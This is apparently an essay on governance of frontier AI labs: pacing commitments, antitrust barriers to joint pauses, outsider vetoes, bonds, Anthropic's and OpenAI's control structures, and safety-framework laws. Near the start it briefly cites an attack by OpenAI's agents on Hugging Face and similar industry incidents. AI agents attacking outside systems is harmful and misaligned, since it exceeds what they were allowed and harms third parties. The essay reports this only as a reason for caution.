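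The clause about careful competitors probably didn't apply either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down, and said that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. It would be difficult to make that argument in September and then find strong evidence in November that every leading rival had contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic was therefore most likely in the situation that Mowshowitz had found missing from Appendix A.

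### What Anthropic did without waiting for rivals

Meeting the threshold still called for some work regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research, more systematic tests of its models' goals, and detailed logs of its AI development to help it detect dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems. None of these plans requires it to stop training.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay that moved the start of the next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, Parekh reports. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

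Amodei also proposed a law that would make every leading lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The difference between that period and 14 days roughly measures the extra delay he would accept only if his rivals had to wait too.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of human control, six 14-day waits would gain only 84 days. He argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

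Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a forecasting model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. His figures are medians from wide ranges. He assumes that labs keep to the waiting periods throughout the period of rapid progress, with the longer one starting in January 2027.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
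|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay may still improve safety if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its model weights.

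A waiting period is easier to check than most of Appendix A. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could see when training ended and when researchers began using the model, without knowing anything about rivals. However, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.

### Would a joint promise be legal?

Labs could agree to slow down together instead of guessing what their rivals will do, but competition law makes this risky. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output, and agreeing to delay new models could count as doing so. Offenders can face criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

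Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts an agreed pause, joint testing and sharing incident reports among the useful forms of cooperation. He examines legal concerns including limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. He argues that fear of a lawsuit can deter labs from cooperating even if that fear is not well founded. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allowed. Late that year, US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies with less guidance.

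A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the engineers could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim. They would have a better case for shared testing standards that left each lab free to decide when to release its models.

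Appendix A carries much less risk because Anthropic adopted it alone and no rival has agreed to anything. But even a public offer can create legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, which had used a call with stock analysts to signal that it would end a price war if its main rival cooperated. A lab would be wise to consult its lawyers before publicly offering to delay a particular model if a named competitor does the same.

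This may help explain why public agreement among the labs' leaders has produced so little joint action. Within hours of Amodei's September call to slow down, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had all endorsed it (Trent 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Informal encouragement from officials might not be enough, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that such encouragement did not excuse oil companies that had acted together to raise prices.

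Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new laws modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. A compulsory waiting period would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because labs would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with one another.

Labs would still need evidence about their rivals to keep a conditional promise, but exchanging details of unreleased models could itself break competition law. An outside evaluator could confirm that each lab had met a standard without revealing its secrets to the others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their compute. If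 every leading lab published comparable figures, a sudden acceleration at one would be harder to hide.

An American law or antitrust exemption would not cover every competitor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would have to involve several well-resourced labs "in multiple countries". An American lab whose caution depends on what all its rivals do will therefore also need reliable information about labs in China, where US regulators can't send an evaluator.

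## Giving outsiders the power to refuse a change

Labs can drop a safety promise if only the labs that made it have to agree, whether that is one lab or several. A safety term resists renegotiation only if changing it requires the consent of someone who would lose from its removal, can observe the change, and can't easily be replaced or bought off.

Let *G* be what the parties who want the change would gain from it in total. They can buy the consent of the person who holds the veto, which costs at least *L*, that person's own loss if the term goes. They can replace the holder with someone more agreeable, at a cost of *R*. Or they can make the change in secret and risk a penalty *P* if someone discovers it, which happens with probability *q*. The term is safe if all three routes cost more than the change is worth:

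G < L, G < R and G < qP

In the earlier example of a testing clause, the lab and its cloud provider would gain 35 by deleting the clause, and everyone else would lose 90. A representative who counted that whole loss as their own would refuse even an offer of the full 35. But the lab and provider would install a different representative if they could do so for 10. They would also delete the clause secretly if doing so carried a 40 per cent chance of a fine of 50, because the expected fine would be only 20.

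A veto also creates a new opportunity for hold-up. If better evidence showed that the clause was no longer worth keeping, the veto holder could demand most of what the lab and provider would gain from deleting it in return for consent. A good design therefore needs a way to remove a mistaken term.

### Rights for people outside the contract

American courts let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties meant to give that outsider a right. Under Section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, the parties can make this right irrevocable from the start. If the contract doesn't do so, they can alter or cancel the right until the outsider materially changes its position in reliance on the promise, sues to enforce it, or accepts it at the request of one of the parties. Lawyers then say that the right has vested.

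Suppose a lab and a cloud provider agree that METR, the non-profit evaluator, will test each new model before the provider sells it, and that METR can enforce this. If they delete the clause the next day and tell METR, it probably has no claim. But if METR has already hired staff for the tests, the lab and provider need its consent to delete the clause. A sunk investment weakens the party that made it in a hold-up, but here it gives METR a veto. English law has had a similar rule since the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, although the parties can exclude it in their contract.

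The rule rarely helps the public as a whole. In *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a warehouse burned down after a water company failed to keep up the pressure it had promised a city. New York's highest court would not let the warehouse owner sue, because it found no intention in the contract to make the company answerable to every resident. A lab and provider would have to name a beneficiary deliberately, but commercial contracts routinely include a clause that denies rights to all outsiders.

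The drafters would also choose which outsiders to name as beneficiaries with a veto. METR can observe a great deal, but it would lose little money if the tests stopped, and it needs the lab's goodwill for its other work. An insurer that would pay for an accident has more money at stake. Naming several beneficiaries makes the veto more expensive to buy, but also makes it more likely that one of them will demand money before agreeing to remove a clause that should go. Having the veto expire, for example after two years, would limit how long a beneficiary could preserve an obsolete test.

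### Bonds and hostages

A lab could instead deposit money that it forfeits if it weakens a safeguard. Oliver Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) analyses such arrangements as hostages, a term borrowed from kings who exchanged hostages to support a treaty. A hostage deters a breach because the giver values it. But a holder that also values it may look for an excuse to keep it, so Williamson argued that the best hostage is precious to the giver and nearly worthless to the holder.

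A cash bond is a poor hostage by that standard, because everybody values cash. If a rival lab received the forfeited money, it would have a reason to allege a breach. Dewatripont and Maskin worried about the opposite danger, that the outsider would take a small bribe to waive the penalty. A lab could reduce both problems by having an evaluator on a fixed fee decide whether it had broken the promise, and by sending any forfeited money to a charity with no power to waive the penalty.

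American coal mining shows how bonds can fail. Since 1977, federal law has required mining companies to post bonds for restoring the land. Regulators release the bonds in stages as the work is done. Some states let large companies guarantee the work themselves, without collateral. When Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, those states held promises from insolvent companies. A bond made up of a lab's own shares would have a similar weakness, because a serious accident could destroy their value just when the public needed the bond.

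A cash bond held outside the lab avoids this, but it is expensive. Suppose dropping a safeguard would earn a lab $5 billion and the evaluator has a 50 per cent chance of proving a breach. The bond must then exceed $10 billion to deter the lab. Anthropic has enough cash to post that much. If the money would earn 10 percentage points more in the business than it does as a bond, a $10 billion bond would cost Anthropic $1 billion a year.

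Even a well-designed bond sets a price on breaking the promise but gives nobody the power to refuse a change. If the lab's gain from breaking the promise grows to $20 billion as the race tightens, it will forfeit the money and break the promise anyway. This also makes a bond less rigid than a veto, since a lab can pay to escape a harmful requirement.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

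Anthropic has given outsiders more formal power than most companies have. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust that the company added to this structure. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, that lets them elect some of the company's directors. The number they could elect grew over time.

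Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds detail on who holds them.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
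| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' voting majority does not depend on how many ordinary shares they keep. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own roughly 10 per cent of the company. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. The Class F share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

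This structure protects Anthropic well against hold-up by investors. A shareholder who wanted faster releases could sell or complain but could not outvote the founders, and Amazon and Google can't add votes to the leverage they already have as suppliers. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Shareholders could not formally remove that authority, although a falling share price would hurt staff and founders and make raising money more expensive.

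The structure is much weaker against a change that Anthropic's own leaders want. The board must consult the trust before amending the company's safety policy, but the trust has no general veto. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees' main recourse is to dismiss directors and appoint new ones, which is slower and more drastic than refusing one amendment.

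They have a better chance of hearing about some changes in time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written shortly before the share sale, reported that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The post also shows how a formal majority can disappear. The trust could fill four of the seven board seats, but one of those four had been empty since May. This left the board split between the trust's three directors and three others, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

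The February 2026 decision to drop the pause commitment is a poor test of the trust, because its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, did not join until April. There is still no public record of the trust blocking anything.

Critics have worried most about who could abolish the trust's powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The lawyers who described the trust in 2023 defended this override as "a kind of failsafe". Without the override, five people who choose their own successors could run a company badly for decades and nobody could remove them.

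Before the share sale, the company's charter did not settle whether the trust could be overruled. As loops noted, converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent, so any power to overrule it had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

If he is right, the people who can remove the veto would gain from removing it. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, each founder's shares would be worth about $21 billion, so a delay that cut Anthropic's value by 5 per cent would cost each of them about $1 billion on paper. All seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which weakens the motive. Employees would face a similar loss, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board that had dismissed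 him. But an override that needs thousands of employees is harder to arrange quietly than one that needs a few large investors, and many of those employees joined because they cared about safety.

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so nobody can influence them through the share price, but they also lose no money if a safeguard disappears. Their *L* consists of reputation and conscience. It may be considerable for people such as Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, but outsiders can't measure it. The trustees also include a global health executive, a national security specialist and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A trustee who can't judge a safety argument may have to rely on the company's staff to explain why a change is harmless.

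KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, describes two further protections. When the founders' share disappears, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for new shareholders to take over the board quickly. Directors must also follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, even if the trust's share passes to someone who isn't committed to it.

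The second protection depends on who can sue. Delaware law gives the public no right to sue a public benefit corporation over its mission. Shareholders can sue if they own at least 2 per cent of the stock or, in a listed company, stock worth at least $2 million if that is less. Two per cent of Anthropic would be worth about $30 billion at the expected valuation, so its listing made a lawsuit far easier to start. It would still be hard to win, because directors have wide discretion over how they balance the interests.

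### The OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI's equivalent of the trust is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. After the restructuring of October 2025, the foundation owned about 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation and could appoint and remove its directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to block OpenAI's restructuring. Both agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments. Delaware's Kathy Jennings published the commitments she obtained in a Statement of No Objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

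Under the Delaware terms, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can even halt the release of a model that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings. OpenAI must also notify Jennings before making significant changes to its governance.

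The committee comes closer to having a veto than Anthropic's trust does, because it can stop one release without replacing anybody. But its independence is limited. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. The foundation's wealth is also mostly in OpenAI shares. If halting a release reduced the company's value by $10 billion, the foundation would lose about $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charitable work. Its directors might sincerely decide that medical research was a better use of the money than extra testing.

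Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable when a committee discusses a model's dangerous abilities, but it means that staff, customers and rivals can't tell whether the committee uses its power to stop releases.

The attorneys general are outsiders whom OpenAI can neither appoint nor pay. OpenAI can't cancel its commitments to them the way it could rewrite its own policy, and breaking one would invite a lawsuit over charitable assets. But their offices lack the staff to judge whether a model is dangerous, and both officials are elected, so a successor might care less. A state may also hesitate to confront one of its most valuable companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained a commitment that OpenAI would stay in the state, which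 makes it harder for the company to escape his supervision by moving but also shows how much the state wanted to keep it.

### Supervision as a condition of money, cover and compute

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that none of the labs has yet said who outside the company can stop anything. They distinguish an evaluator, who can inspect and publish findings, from a supervisor, who can also order a halt. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they disclose this interest.

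One proposal would place a team inside each lab with an employee's access, paid from a fund that all participating labs contribute to. The team could stop a short, published list of actions: a training run above a stated size, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. The person with this power would not report to the chief executive. Each override would be recorded with a name and a reason, as would the supervisor's own decisions not to act. The proposal's example is the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had expressed concern about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

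A contract could create such a supervisor without a new law. But Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract is weakest in the cases where it is most needed. A lab facing a stop that would waste years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want funders, insurers, cloud providers and customers to require supervision before they give a lab money, insurance or compute.

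This condition would strongly discourage a lab from dismissing the supervisor, because the lab could lose its chips and credit if it did. It works only if the organisations imposing it would enforce it, and some of them would lose far more than others by waiving it.

A cloud provider is the most powerful of these outsiders and perhaps the least reliable. SpaceX would lose up to $9.3 billion by cutting Anthropic off for three months, unless another tenant rented the machines. A provider that distributes the lab's models also earns money from an early release. If a provider judged whether a lab was behaving safely, it could use that power for other purposes. Anthropic might reasonably fear this after Musk's claim that SpaceX could reclaim its compute if Claude harmed humanity. The condition for cutting off compute would be safer if it depended on whether an independent supervisor was still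 in place rather than on the provider's opinion.

Insurers have a direct interest in preventing accidents because they pay for the damage. American boiler insurers, for example, began inspecting their customers' equipment in the 1860s. But an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, so insurance protects best against accidents whose damage falls within it. Suppose weaker testing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an AI accident that would cause $100 billion of damage. That raises the expected harm by $2 billion, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would lose only $20 million more on average and might waive its testing condition for a slightly higher premium.

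Lenders can put conditions in a loan, and a loan with hundreds of lenders is harder to renegotiate than one with a single bank. But bond investors often agree to relax a condition for a modest fee if they still expect the borrower to repay them. On the $36 billion debt deal for Anthropic's chips, a 0.25 per cent fee would be $90 million, far less than an early release might be worth.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to an encouraging precedent. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's clearing house inspected its member banks and could expel those that failed inspection. The members had a strong reason to be strict because they guaranteed one another's debts in a panic. AI labs have no such shared liability, and although an accident at one lab may damage the others' reputations, it may also remove a competitor.

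A lab can still escape the conditions if even one large provider offers compute without them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the binding stops to take effect only after a set number of labs have signed, so that no lab disadvantages itself by going first. They concede that a contract "will not hold the unwilling" and see it as a way to build expertise until governments pass laws.

### Buying safety with cheap compute

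A supplier that wanted safer AI could also change its prices. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a lab's chance of winning the race, and any disaster harms every lab. Writing *X* for compute, *p* for performance and *s* for the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, they assume

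p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

If a lab doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of safety change by a factor of 2 to the power *α* − *θβ*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the lab starts with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Doubling both kinds of spending cuts that chance to about 8.5 per cent if *θ* is 0.5, but raises it to about 11.7 per cent if *θ* is 1.5, because the added capability then increases the risk by more than the extra safety work reduces it. If all labs are identical, a higher compute price for everyone makes the outcome safer only if *θ* is greater than *α/β*.

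Subsidising one lab can make disaster more or less likely, depending partly on the size of the subsidy. A small subsidy can raise the risk for the same reason that cheaper compute can. A very large one leaves the other labs practically unable to compete, so the favoured lab no longer has to hurry and can spend its cheap compute on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as small as the supplier likes. Subsidising a lab that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more concerned often makes matters worse.

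This gives a supplier a way to influence safety without a clause that anyone could renegotiate, but it depends on strong assumptions. One is that the prize for winning is fixed, so the leader gains nothing by building a still more powerful system. In reality, a lab with cheap compute could use its lead to earn more, and the supplier can't ensure that the chips go to safety work.

The subsidy would also make the lab very vulnerable to the supplier. If the lab paid $1 billion a month for compute that cost $3 billion elsewhere, leaving would cost it $2 billion a month, so the supplier could later demand almost anything that cost the lab less than that. A supplier that had made one lab dominant for the sake of safety would control the most powerful AI company in the world, and nobody could veto the supplier's decisions.

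### Following a framework and being free to change it

A statute can make a safety framework binding by requiring a lab to follow whatever framework is currently in force, or by limiting the lab's freedom to replace that framework with a weaker one. Lawmakers have mostly required labs to follow their current frameworks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
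|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Must a lab follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Can the lab amend it alone? | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, but it must inform the EU's AI Office and still satisfy the Act |
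| Can the regulator stop a model? | No | No | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must follow their framework, report serious safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties.

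The maximum fine is tiny for the largest labs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone would do little to deter a company with a valuable release at stake, though a prosecution would also bring bad publicity and force the lab to disclose documents.

Enforcement also depends on how a framework is worded, as an early dispute showed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and admitted that the text was ambiguous. A lab that writes its own rules can write them loosely, and the state then has to prove that the lab broke a rule that can reasonably be read in two ways.

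A lab's freedom to amend its framework matters even more. Because a lab has 30 days to publish a material change, it could weaken a safeguard, release a model under the new version the next day, and explain the change three weeks later. The attorney general could punish the lab for violating the old framework while it was in force, but not for replacing it.

New York's law changed in much the same way as the promises it regulates. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the text much closer to California's. The final law does add an office in the state's Department of Financial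 Services to oversee the labs, and it requires them to report a serious incident within 72 hours.

The European rules go further because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks say. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

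A signatory can still choose its own risk thresholds and revise them. But if it drastically weakens its framework or leaves the code, its duty under the Act remains, and the Commission can demand changes or take the model off the European market. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. This regime is the only one of the three in which an outsider can reject the result of an amendment, though only after the amendment is made.

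A lab can respond by keeping a model out of Europe, and governments can come under pressure. Congress could override the Californian and New York laws with a single act, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The European Commission has to consider trade relations with the United States. Yet giving up the European market is expensive for a lab, and a legislature has to change a law in public, where opponents can organise, while a board can amend a policy in private.

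Regulators may also keep a bad rule, because an official who approves a dangerous change will get the blame if something goes wrong, whereas few people notice the harm from an outdated test. That is a good reason not to require their permission for every amendment.

American electricity regulation offers a compromise. A utility that wants to change its wholesale rates must normally give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission 60 days' notice. The change then takes effect unless the commission objects, and the commission can suspend it for up to five months while it investigates. A law on AI could similarly let a lab strengthen a safeguard at once but make it wait before weakening one. The regulator would need staff who understand the models and enough time to examine them, though five months is a long time in AI. But an obsolete requirement would bind the lab only for a limited time, and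 a lab under pressure from an investor or a supplier could truthfully say that it had no power to agree to the change immediately.
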